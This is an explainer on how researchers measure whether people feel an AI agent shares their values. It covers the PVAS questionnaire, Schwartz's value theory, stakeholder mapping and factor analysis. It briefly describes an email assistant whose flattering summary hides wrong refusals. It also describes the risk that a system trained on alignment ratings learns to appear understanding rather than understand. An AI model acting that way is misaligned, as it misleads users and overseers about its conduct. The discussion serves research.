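# Measuring whether people feel an AI agent is aligned with them, and letting them tell it their values

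## What it means for a person to feel that an agent is aligned

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit what people consider important. The problem is greater with agents, which act on a person's behalf without waiting for approval at every step, because nobody checks each result before it takes effect. Most alignment research concerns how to train such systems. Two other tasks are finding out whether the people an agent affects feel that it acts on what matters to them, and giving those people ways to tell the agent what matters. Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, is relevant to both.

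*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that answers email while its user is away. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The user values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the user's name and cites the user's rules. But the user would have granted this request, because the emergency was severe enough that care for the student outweighed the rule.

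The assistant had the facts and the precedents, and one of the user's values, consistency, shaped its reply. But it didn't know how much weight the user gives consistency relative to care, or how serious an emergency must be before care matters more. Hegemann and colleagues' diagnosis, that the assistant lacked the values behind the precedents, is therefore nearly right.

### Values, goals and preferences

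A value is something a person holds important across situations, such as honesty or security, and it guides their choices. A goal is a concrete end that a person pursues in a given task, in service of one or more values. A preference is a ranking of the options at hand, given the person's goals and values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, arrived at this three-level scheme by reviewing the alignment literature, and Hegemann and colleagues built on it.

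In the email case, consistency and care are values, dealing fairly with this year's thesis students might be the goal, and the preference is to grant this request rather than refuse it. The mailbox holds only a list of past preferences, the requests that the user turned down. Many different sets of values would produce the same list. A supervisor who never bends a rule and one who bends it for a death in the family would have the same record until a bereaved student made a request. McKinlay and colleagues make the same point about goals, arguing that someone who audits an agent's goals will not necessarily be able to tell which values led to them.

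Alignment research has mostly not distinguished between the three. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment using a list of thirteen questions. It reports that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. Typically, a language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater (a person, or increasingly another model) picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and then train the model to make that number as large as possible. Nobody in this procedure has to say what a value is or whose values the system should follow, and 91% of the papers named no particular group of people for this purpose.

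It seems safest to treat those percentages as rough and read "79%" as "most". Smart and colleagues started from four landmark papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cite them, sorted these by citation count and kept 94. Because the search started from preference learning, it was likely to find many papers about preferences. The papers were also harder to code than one would guess from the headline figures. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement). On preferences versus principles, they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. Kappa tends to be low when most answers fall on one side, so these values don't discredit the coding. However, the review reports overall agreement of around 85%, while the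 fifteen rows of its agreement table average about 70%.

The direction of the finding is better supported, because others reached it in different ways. McKinlay and colleagues used a different search and also found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. *Position* (2024), a literature review that argues for treating alignment as a two-way process between people and AI, lists "intentions" and "instructions" among the terms used this way. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes the underlying assumption that preferences are values made concrete, and that a machine that matches the preferences must therefore match the values.

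*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) seems to offer the right fix. People construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as a proxy for those things, but they are a poor target. The user's old refusals are decent evidence about the user, but an assistant that tries to reproduce them will send the wrong email.

### Schwartz's nineteen values

Anyone who wants to work with values directly needs some account of which values there are and how to find out a given person's. Most of the alignment papers that McKinlay and colleagues reviewed took theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory of 1992 had ten basic values. In 2012 Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, proposed a finer version with nineteen, which Schwartz and colleagues tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. *Personal Values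 and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a study that used the Polish version of the questionnaire, sorts the nineteen into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability, universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |
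| Self-enhancement | achievement, power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal, tradition, humility |

The theory is about how people prioritize values, since nearly everyone endorses nearly all of them to some degree. Some of the values also conflict in the theory, such as security and self-direction. Benevolence–caring is probably the closest match for the email user's care for the student, and conformity–rules for their attachment to consistent treatment.

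Researchers measure the theory's values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a fictitious person of the respondent's gender, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For example, one item for universalism–nature is "It is important to her to care for nature." To score each value, researchers average its three answers and then, by convention, subtract the respondent's mean across all 57 items.

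Suppose the email user answers 6, 6 and 5 on benevolence–caring and 4, 5 and 4 on conformity–rules. The averages are 5.67 and 4.33. If the user's mean over all 57 answers is 5, the centred scores are +0.67 and −0.67. Subtracting the mean corrects for people who tick high numbers throughout and leaves the relative standing of each value. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes recent criticism of centring and also reports its tests on the raw scores, which is a sensible precaution for anyone using the questionnaire.

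The questionnaire has a relatively long record. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) examined answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, reliability varied by value. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers to a value's three items move together, ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism–nature. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts to validate the theory in Chinese samples as inconsistent.

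Smart and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to the theory. They call it "ultimately monistic" because it settles conflicts between values through a hierarchy of importance, and they prefer an anthropological view in which values get their meaning from particular social settings. The label seems wrong, since ranking nineteen values by importance does not commit anyone to the claim that one thing explains the worth of all the others. The point about settings is stronger, as the email case shows. A profile that ranks caring above rules would suggest granting every extension, yet this user had refused several. Such scores describe general priorities, but this case depended on how severe one emergency was.

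So a PVQ-RR profile is a poor set of instructions for an agent. It works better as a baseline record of someone's values, made independently of the agent under study. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses it this way to study what people think of a chatbot's attempts to infer their values from a month of conversation.

### Perceived and tested alignment

Perceived alignment is how far a person who has observed an agent judges that it shares their values, goals and preferences. Tested alignment is how well the agent's behaviour fits the person's values, as measured by a check that does not rely on that person's impression of the agent.

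To check the email assistant, someone could show the user a stack of student requests without the assistant's replies, ask how the user would answer each one, and compare those answers with the assistant's. The user is still the authority on their own values, as they have to be, but nobody asks them what they think of the assistant.

Perceived alignment can differ from actual alignment. As long as the user does not open the folder of sent mail, perceived alignment may stay high while the assistant keeps refusing extensions to students who deserve them. A warm line in its weekly summary about how much the user cares for students may raise the user's opinion of the assistant, though the refusals continue. The user could also underestimate alignment if the assistant grants the right extensions in a tone so curt that the user concludes it has no idea what matters.

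Even when alignment can be checked, the impression of it is worth measuring, mostly because people act on that impression. As Hegemann and colleagues point out, users have no access to a system's internal objectives, so they can judge an agent only by the behaviour they observe. They use that judgement to decide whether to give it more work, monitor it, correct it or switch it off. If they judge wrongly, they will leave an agent that serves them badly uncorrected, or abandon one that serves them well, and a researcher who looks only at the agent will not see either mistake.

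Older questionnaires do not measure whether a person feels that an agent is aligned with them. Some measure trust, which is whether the person can rely on a system for a task, and others measure teaming, which is how well the two work together. A user might trust an email assistant completely to write clear, punctual, courteous refusals and still feel that it does not share their values.

Hegemann and colleagues give the further reason that agents will act in more situations than any study can cover, and that perceived alignment generalises beyond the situations tested in a way that task-level measures do not. This is harder to accept, because the user's impression also rests on a limited number of emails. The user is predicting how the assistant will handle the rest, and that prediction may be wrong in cases nobody has seen yet. Perceived alignment can measure what the user expects from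 the assistant, but as evidence of what the assistant will do with the next family emergency, it has the same limitation as task-level measures.

Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale (PVAS), a 13-item questionnaire, to measure perceived alignment, and they suggest that its scores could be used to train AI systems. They warn, however, that a system trained to raise the score may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand. They recommend pairing any such training signal with behavioural tests that do not depend on the user's impression. The same advice applies to a design team that keeps whichever version of an assistant users rate highest, because the team is also optimising for that score, though more slowly.

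An agent's behavior also concerns people other than its user. A stakeholder is anyone who uses an agent, pays for it, is responsible for it or is affected by what it does. That includes the student who got the refusal, who may not even know that software wrote it. McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment papers focus mainly on developers and users, so people in the student's position tend to get little attention.

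### Alignment as a continuing process

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which aims to express abstract values and act on them in diverse contexts. The process has to work within the cognitive limits of both parties and amid the conflicting demands of different groups. It has an identification stage, in which people communicate their values and someone turns them into a form the agent can act on, and a calibration stage, in which people and agents notice misalignment and correct it. Work moves back and forth between the stages because a correction often reveals a value that nobody had identified. In the email case, the user discovers such a value on finding the refusal in the sent folder.

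Alignment is an ongoing process because what counts as aligned keeps changing, at several speeds. It can change from one decision to the next, since a care robot may need to weigh values differently for a patient and for a relative in the next room. It can also change over a longer period. If a social media user who wanted entertainment decides to protect their mental health, a recommender that served the old goal well becomes misaligned without having changed. Over generations, societies reinterpret their values, as they did when duelling stopped being a respectable way to defend one's honour. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that a person will still feel the agent is aligned six months later.

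This picture comes from a review of 172 papers, 85 of which a single coder analysed in full. The search covered computer science papers in English up to November 2023, and McKinlay and colleagues acknowledge a Western slant. Among these papers, they found that calibration was neglected, few tests involved people as well as agents, and no research explicitly aimed to help people express their values, goals and preferences better. In the review's 2025 preprint, they suggest that the field of human-computer interaction could show how to find out from stakeholders whether an agent feels aligned to them, and could provide better ways for people to tell agents their values.

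The preprint treats both measuring whether people feel the agent is aligned and letting them report their values as part of calibration. But reporting belongs at least as much to the identification stage, where the agent first forms its picture of the person. Reporting is a form of value elicitation, which is any procedure that gets people to express their values in a form that others, or a machine, can use.

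Reporting without measuring goes wrong because people struggle to state their values without concrete examples. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) adds that users may also struggle to tell which AI behaviours fit the values they have. If asked for instructions in advance, the email user would probably answer "be consistent", which is sincere but produces the refusal. The defect in the report comes to light only when someone checks how the user feels about the results and whether the replies match what the user would have written.

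If users can rate an assistant but not report their values, a low rating shows the developer that something is wrong, but not whether the assistant should be kinder, stricter, or quicker to ask. The user has to explain what should change, for example by saying that "a serious family emergency comes before the rule". After that, it is worth asking for the rating again. A test of alignment also depends on reporting, because it compares the assistant's behaviour with a record of the person's values.

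In some designs, the agent infers the user's values, and the user accepts, revises or rejects its account. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes alignment as this kind of exchange, and found that the AI's account reshaped how participants saw their own values. Participants who fill in the PVQ-RR after reading such an account may repeat some of what the agent told them, which would make the agent look better aligned than it was. They therefore need to complete the baseline questionnaire before they read the agent's account.

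## Deciding whom to ask and which method to use

Researchers need to choose participants first, because that choice limits what any later questionnaire or interview can show. For example, a study that recruits only users of the email assistant won't include the student whose request the assistant refused.

### Listing the stakeholders

In value sensitive design, designers study stakeholders' values from the start of a project. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but don't interact with it. Designers can usually identify direct stakeholders easily, but *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) warns that they may miss important indirect groups.

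With agents, the direct group should also be split, because it can include both the person who gives the orders and the person the agent acts on. A usable list has at least five groups: the people who instruct the agent, the people it acts on, whoever buys it, the operators who configure it and step in when it fails, and members of the public who are around it or are worse off because of it. One person can belong to several of these groups.

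The easiest way to fill in the list is to take the agent's tasks one at a time. For each task, the researcher asks who starts it, who it is done to or for, who chose its goal, and who bears the consequences if it goes wrong. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, organized their interviews around tasks in this way. Their robot takes nursing-home residents to therapy. It receives the assignment, finds the resident, reminds them of the appointment, guides them to the room, keeps in contact on the way and hands them over. While searching the corridors, it overtakes other residents, who wanted it to signal and pass on their left. Its small talk might mention a resident's family, so relatives have an interest in conversations they never hear. All the relatives in the study disliked the idea of giving the robot family information.

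*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that everyone on the planet could in theory be an indirect stakeholder, and that value sensitive design leaves the researcher to decide who matters most. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems open to the public. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* prioritizes indirect stakeholders who feel strong effects and large groups who feel moderate ones. That is a sensible default, but the researcher has to guess how strong the effects are before asking anybody. It helps to ask early interviewees who else the agent affects, and to record which groups the study leaves out and why.

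A study that samples a broad group, such as a bank's loan applicants, might include too few people from the groups that the system treats worst. In its example of a bank's loan system, *ECHO* (2025) lists women applicants and applicants from ethnic minorities separately from applicants in general, and also includes applicants' families and other banks. The people an agent acts on can also be the hardest to recruit. In child welfare, where agencies use algorithms to help place children, *Which Humans?* (2025) warns that designing without foster youth, foster families and caseworkers can lead to decisions that harm the children.

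### A care robot that obeys its purchaser

*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), a Robohub article by the think tank Open Roboethics Initiative, describes a case in which a robot's purchaser and its user want different things. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to cook or fetch things, so a care robot does both for her. Her doctor has advised her to quit drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink.

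Suppose the purchaser is a worried relative who chose the health goal on the doctor's advice and set the robot to refuse Emma's requests for a drink. Emma gives the robot instructions and is also the person it acts on. The operator might be a home-care company that can change the settings and gets the call if Emma falls while reaching for the bottle herself. The public includes the neighbour she asks to buy the drink instead and the people who pay for her treatment through insurance or taxes.

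The refusal counts in the robot's favour if a researcher asks the relative whether the robot acts on what matters to them, but probably counts against it if the researcher asks Emma. Both can be right about their own values, and an average of their ratings would describe neither of them, so combining answers across groups is a separate problem. The relative's account of what Emma really wants can't replace her own. She may well want to stop drinking and also resent a machine that decides for her, and an interview should allow her to express both.

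The Initiative polled the public and got 325 responses. More than three quarters thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if Emma owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. A parallel case, about a severely obese man who asks for junk food, showed the same pattern. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. This split may be consistent with the earlier answers, although Robohub presents it as a contrast, because the people who changed their answers may be the same people who think ownership should matter. The respondents were volunteers judging an invented patient, who is described as an alcoholic in the first sentence of the text, so their answers are weak evidence of what people in Emma's position want.

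Zhong and Schmiedel asked people in a nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses to go to therapy has the final say, but every group except the residents emphasized that the robot should try to persuade the resident first. Caregivers also thought that some residents should not walk back alone, putting safety ahead of autonomy in those cases. Draper and Sorell (2017) had earlier asked 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK about such conflicts for *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*. According to Zhong and Schmiedel's summary, those participants also ranked autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

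None of Zhong and Schmiedel's five groups represented the robot's purchaser. This is a serious gap for anyone designing Emma's robot, because the purchaser is the one who can overrule her.

### The steps of value sensitive design

Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical work, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual work, they decide whom the technology affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical work, they interview or observe those people. In the technical work, they examine how particular features support or obstruct the values, and change the features where necessary.

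In the conceptual work for Emma's robot, the designers would list the roles above and the values involved, including health and independence. In the empirical work, they would interview Emma, the relative and the operator separately. In the technical work, they could compare a robot that always refuses with the options that poll respondents suggested. One respondent wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to program it together.

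Asking more than one group can change a design. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. Medical staff thought filming should stop when the person asked, while caregivers considered watching part of their duty. The findings led to software that analyses how the person's joints move and does not store the camera data.

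Designers can also use software to look for conflicts between values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns stakeholders' values into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". In its health-monitoring example, one rule requires an alert to a caregiver if a patient stops the monitoring while at high risk. Another rule blocks the alert if the patient has asked for privacy and has not agreed to involve others. A checking tool can find situations in which both rules apply, but it can't determine which should take priority. Silva Junior and colleagues leave that decision to the stakeholders, so Emma and her relative can discuss the conflict before the robot arrives.

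### Starting from a list of values or from the people

A researcher can give people a fixed list of values and ask which matter to them, or let people talk about a situation and work out afterwards which values they expressed. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, favour the second approach because predefined values do not carry over well between groups and contexts and are too abstract to build from.

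With a list, though, everyone answers the same question, so the researcher can compare groups and repeat the measurement a year later. A list also helps people who care about something but would not have thought to name it. The PVQ-RR is one such list, with items based on Schwartz's nineteen values.

Zhong and Schmiedel used both approaches. They first asked interviewees open questions about each of the robot's tasks, then had them pick the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. This is the right order, since seeing the cards first would influence the open answers. Participants chose every card at least once, but that is weak support for the list because each person made 18 picks, three for each of six tasks. The open answers were more informative, adding eight values that were not on the cards. One of these was individuality, meaning that the robot adapts to each resident's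 needs and preferences. It was the second most mentioned value in the whole study, after competence.

However, some of that result comes from the researchers' own coding. Interviewees who said that the robot should talk about a resident's life story connected this with the curiosity card, and the researchers added the label "individuality". A second team member coded the material independently, which helps, but both coders were on the project. Researchers who draw values out of people still apply their own categories, but they do so later, when the participants are no longer there to object.

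*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that starts from conflicts. Developers make rough assumptions about people's values, model how the agent and those people interact, and use simulation to find situations where values could clash. They show these situations to stakeholders, revise the assumptions and repeat. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car passes a cyclist legally but too close for comfort. By varying the lighting and the road surface, the developers might learn that, besides distance, cyclists care about splashing water and noise, which they might not mention if asked an abstract question about "safety".

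For most studies, it seems best to start with open questions about concrete situations and use a list afterwards only if the researcher needs to compare numbers across groups.

### Two tools for design teams

Sadek and colleagues' framework is a workshop format for teams developing chatbots and voice assistants. It addresses a common complaint that technical staff do not know what to do with workshop results and come to see them as extra work. In each of its three activities, the development team and outside stakeholders work separately and then merge their results.

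In the first activity, the developers write down what the technology can do, using metaphors where necessary, while the stakeholders write scenarios based on what matters to them. Together they match capabilities to scenarios, which also reveals unmet needs and capabilities nobody asked for. Next, the stakeholders identify and rank the values behind the matches, and note whether each value came from them or from the developers. Meanwhile, the developers turn the matches into design requirements, and the whole group decides which requirements to keep. In the third activity, both sides draw flowcharts of conversations and act them out, and the transcript serves as a first prototype.

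The 2024 paper proposes an evaluation but reports no results. The plan is to interview workshop participants and then show target users two scripts, one from the workshop and one by an independent designer with the same brief. The users would rate how well each script fits the intended values and their own. This would measure perceived alignment, and the comparison script is a good idea. But a workshop involves many more people and hours than one designer, so the workshop script could score higher because of the extra effort rather than the framework.

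The HRI Value Compass is a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI). To build it, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, 2025) drew a list of values from 43 publications on social robots and revised it in two focus groups with experts in ethics and philosophy. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Researchers describe who will use the robot, where and why, then go through questions about each topic.

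Abbo and colleagues recruited 46 researchers to evaluate the tool, and 20 finished, each applying it to two scenarios. They agreed that it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 out of 5), but were lukewarm about using it in future (2.90). They gave it a usability score of 68.38 out of 100, about average for digital tools, and found the task mentally demanding. Abbo and colleagues conclude that the tool is effective, but this goes further than the evidence because the study had no comparison group, recruited participants through professional contacts, and lost more than half of them.

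Lists can also define the same value differently. The Compass uses "autonomy" for freedom of thought and "agency" for physical freedom, so a robot that nags Emma raises a problem of autonomy and one that physically restrains her raises a problem of agency. Zhong and Schmiedel's card for autonomy covers both. A more basic limitation of the Compass is that designers can complete the whole exercise without speaking to Emma, so they can use it to prepare questions for her but not to learn her answers.

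### Why designers should not answer for others

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, tested how far designers' values match other people's. They surveyed a sample of 743 people that matched the US census on age, gender, race, region and income, along with 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 remained, respectively.

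Respondents chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of twelve. In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than this sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. A practitioner who guessed the public's priorities from their own would probably put too much weight on fairness and too little on safety.

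Respondents also rated values in particular settings, such as a clinic or a film-streaming service. Practitioners gave lower ratings than the public on five of the seven values, even after controlling for personal traits such as gender and politics. The gaps were modest, roughly 0.06 to 0.10 against baseline scores of about 0.8. When values conflicted, practitioners favoured fairness over performance more often than the public did, but after controlling for personal traits, none of the five trade-offs differed between the groups by a statistically significant amount.

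The practitioners were also a convenience sample. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the original 175 through an open call on Twitter, and 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample. The exact gaps may therefore not hold for AI practitioners in general. The study is still a good reason not to let designers answer for others, because even practitioners who cared enough about the subject to volunteer had different priorities from the public. One member of the public can't answer for the rest either. The setting, the group and all the personal traits together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings, so people within the same group disagreed a great deal.

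### Matching the method to the question

After choosing the participants, the researcher can choose a method that suits the study's question. Interviews with twenty people can explain why residents object to a robot but can't establish how many object. A diary, in which people note moments when an agent acted against what mattered to them, records events they would forget by the time of an interview. For field logs, Rakow and colleagues suggest recording what the agent does and letting stakeholders flag behaviour they dislike. If the log leaves out the relevant context, though, nobody can reconstruct the conflict later.

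Researchers who write their own questions risk leading people toward an answer. "Should the robot enable Emma's addiction?" and "Should the robot respect Emma's choice?" are both about giving Emma the same drink, but they encourage different answers. Pilot tests help, and Jakesch and colleagues ran several to find explanations that people understood. They also randomized the order of the values in each conflict.

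Consultation that changes nothing is harder to detect, because the sessions may still go well. Before a workshop, the organizer should write down which design decisions are still open and who has the authority to change them. If the purchaser has already fixed the robot's health goals and will not reconsider, the organizer should tell Emma before she agrees to attend.

The sample sizes in the table are rules of thumb.

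| Question | Method | What it can show | Usual sample | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common is a view, and do groups differ? | Questionnaire | Ratings that are comparable across groups | Hundreds, with about 100 or more per group | Convenience sample; leading wording |
| Why do people feel as they do? | Interview | Reasons, and values missing from the researcher's list | 15–30, with several from each group | Leading questions; coding that reflects the researcher's categories |
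| When does the agent go wrong in daily life? | Diary | Particular incidents, recorded soon after they happen | 10–30 people over one to four weeks | Participants stop writing, and the keenest remain |
| What should happen when values conflict? | Workshop | Compromises that people accept after hearing each other | 4–10 per session, over several sessions | Consultation that changes nothing; a few voices dominate |
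| Does a particular feature change people's judgement? | Experiment | The effect of the feature that the researcher varies | Dozens to hundreds per version of the agent | Convenience sample judging an artificial case |
| What does the agent do in use? | Field log | Actual behaviour, with any complaints attached | All users, over weeks or months | Missing context; no way for non-users to complain |

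## Measuring perceived alignment with a questionnaire

A researcher can use a questionnaire to compare how aligned two versions of an agent seem to their users, or how aligned one version seems to different groups. The comparison works only if the items measure the same thing each time. Until recently, researchers who studied how well AI systems fit their users' wishes mostly wrote their own rating questions, such as how closely a generated design matched the user's creative intent, so nobody could tell whether a 4 in one study meant the same as a 4 in another. Hegemann and colleagues built the PVAS as a common measure. Most of its weaknesses come from particular steps in how they built it.

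### Collecting and sorting the items

Most of the items come from questionnaires about topics other than perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues searched a database of publications for questionnaires on ten topics in human-AI interaction, including teaming, cooperation and shared understanding. They took 1,429 items from 79 publications, whether or not anyone had validated the originals. They then made the wording general, replacing "writing" or "driving" with "this task" and product names with a placeholder for the agent being studied. One of them reworded 60 items by hand, and a language model reworded most of the rest using examples. After removing duplicates, irrelevant items and items that assumed a particular interface such as chat, they had 274 left.

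Seven experts, each with at least one publication on value alignment or scale development, then rated each item's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). This step checks content validity, which is whether the items cover what the scale is supposed to measure. Hegemann and colleagues kept the 106 items with a mean rating above 2.5. This cutoff is lenient, because an item can pass even if three of the seven experts rate it below the midpoint, for example with four ratings of 3 and three of 2.

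| Stage | People whose answers counted | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting items from publications | – | 1,429 |
| Rewording and removing items | – | 274 |
| Expert ratings | 7 | 106 |
| Exploratory factor analysis | 518 | 15 |
| Confirmatory factor analysis | 259 | 13 |
| Comparison with other scales | 225 | 13 |
| Comparison of paired scenes | 658 | 13 |

The paper's abstract and text give different sample sizes. For the exploratory stage, the abstract gives 607 people and the text gives 601 who finished the survey, but the analysis used the 518 who remained after screening. For the confirmatory stage, according to the text, 296 people finished and 41 were removed at screening, which would leave 255 rather than 259. These differences are too small to affect the results.

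### Finding two factors

The 518 people in the exploratory stage each saw one of six vignettes, short filmed or written scenes that stand in for a live interaction. The vignettes featured a self-driving car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel-planning chatbot, a chatbot with harmful views, and a care robot that enforces its purchaser's health goals against the user's will, much as Emma's does. Participants then rated their agreement with all 106 items from 1 to 5. Hegemann and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, averaged under two seconds per item or gave more than 20 identical answers in a row.

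Factor analysis starts from the correlations between answers. People who agree that an agent "can put itself in my shoes" also tend to agree that it "knows why I prefer a certain action". The method explains this by supposing that both answers depend on one unobserved quantity, called a factor:

answer = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the item depends on the factor. The remainder is whatever is specific to that item, including noise. If two items share only the factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Those two items load .78 and .70 in the final PVAS, so the model predicts a correlation of about .55. Exploratory factor analysis searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once, and researchers don't specify in advance which items belong together. Hegemann and colleagues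 had dropped three items that correlated weakly with the rest, leaving 103 items and 5,253 correlations.

The researcher has to decide how many factors to keep, and here the usual methods gave different results. All of them use eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in the answers each factor accounts for. An eigenvalue of 1 equals one item's worth of variation. The Kaiser criterion keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 and gave eight factors. Parallel analysis keeps the factors that account for more variation than factors from random data would, and gave six. The third method is to plot the eigenvalues and keep the factors that come before the curve flattens. The eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off, so Hegemann and colleagues kept two. They argue that a large pool of overlapping items always produces small secondary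 factors that do not hold up.

This is a fair reason to ignore the Kaiser criterion, which tends to count too many factors in a large pool of items, but a weaker reason to ignore parallel analysis, which is designed to discount factors that chance would produce. *Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* notes that keeping too many factors fills a scale with superfluous constructs, while keeping too few can lose an important one. The extra factors here may have been clusters of near-duplicate items, or they may have been real parts of perceived alignment that the PVAS leaves out, such as whether people feel they can overrule the agent.

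Hegemann and colleagues kept an item only if it loaded at least .60 on one factor and no more than .20 on the other. They dropped 32 items for weak loadings and 56 for loading on both factors, which left 15. Since more than half of the pool reflected both factors to some extent, the finished scale probably separates the factors more cleanly than people's impressions of these agents do.

Value understanding has eight items, including the two about stepping into the user's shoes and knowing the user's reasons. Value manifestation had seven at this point, including "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task". Hegemann and colleagues had defined perceived alignment in terms of values, goals and preferences, but the participants' answers did not group into those three categories. People seem to judge whether the agent understands them and whether it does what they want, without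 judging shared values and shared goals separately.

None of the 13 final items mentions values. One is about whether the agent "understands the world around us", which a well-informed agent could do even if its priorities were very bad.

### Confirming the structure

Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure that the researcher specifies in advance, ideally on new people. Hegemann and colleagues ran it on the sample of 259. They dropped one manifestation item because it nearly duplicated another, and a second because it loaded only .27. The remaining 13 items fitted the two-factor model well. The comparative fit index was .969 (researchers usually want at least .95), and the root mean square error of approximation was .058 (they usually want less than .06).

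The fit looks somewhat better than it should, because it comes from the same sample that was used to decide which items to drop. A clean test would check the 13 items on a third sample. Hegemann and colleagues later recruited 495 more people who filled in only the PVAS, and their answers could be used for this. The test still would not show whether the original pool contained six factors, since it would cover only items selected for fitting two.

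### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a score is free of random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is roughly

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Alpha was .905 for manifestation and .890 for understanding. Both are high but below .95, the level at which researchers start to suspect that the items repeat each other. Alpha rises with the number of items, so scales with similar alphas can differ in how strongly their items correlate. The formula for alpha implies an average correlation of about .66 among the five manifestation items and about .50 among the eight understanding items. The weakest understanding item, on whether the agent realized that it and the user had different approaches to the goal, has a loading of .47, so the factor explains only 22% of the variation in its answers (the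 loading squared).

Hegemann and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the same people twice because, they argued, perceived alignment changes with each interaction and is not a stable trait. That is true of a live agent, but a filmed car behaves the same way every time. Showing people the same vignette again a week later would measure how much their scores move when the agent has not changed, which a team needs to know if it tracks an agent's ratings from month to month.

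### How far the scale overlaps with trust

A new scale should correlate with measures of related things (convergent validity), but not so strongly that it measures the same thing (discriminant validity). Hegemann and colleagues gave 225 people the PVAS and three other questionnaires: Körber's Trust in Automation, a scale for how creepy a technology seems, and a scale for how much a person likes to engage with technology. As they had predicted, people who felt an agent was aligned also trusted it more (correlations of .637 for manifestation and .595 for understanding) and found it less creepy (−.538 and −.449). Liking to engage with technology was only weakly correlated with perceived alignment (.169 and .111).

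To test whether two scales are distinct, Hegemann and colleagues used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT). It divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the average correlation between items within the same scale (strictly, the geometric mean of the two within-scale averages). If items correlate .60 on average within each scale and .45 across scales, the ratio is .45/.60, or .75. At a ratio of 1, items correlate as strongly across scales as within them, so the scales are not distinct. They set the upper limit at .85.

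The highest ratio was .759, between value manifestation and the reliability and competence part of the trust questionnaire. That passes, but the two still overlap substantially. The ratio estimates what their correlation would be without measurement error, so squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, about 58%. If a new version of an agent gets higher manifestation scores, the reason may be mostly that it seems more competent.

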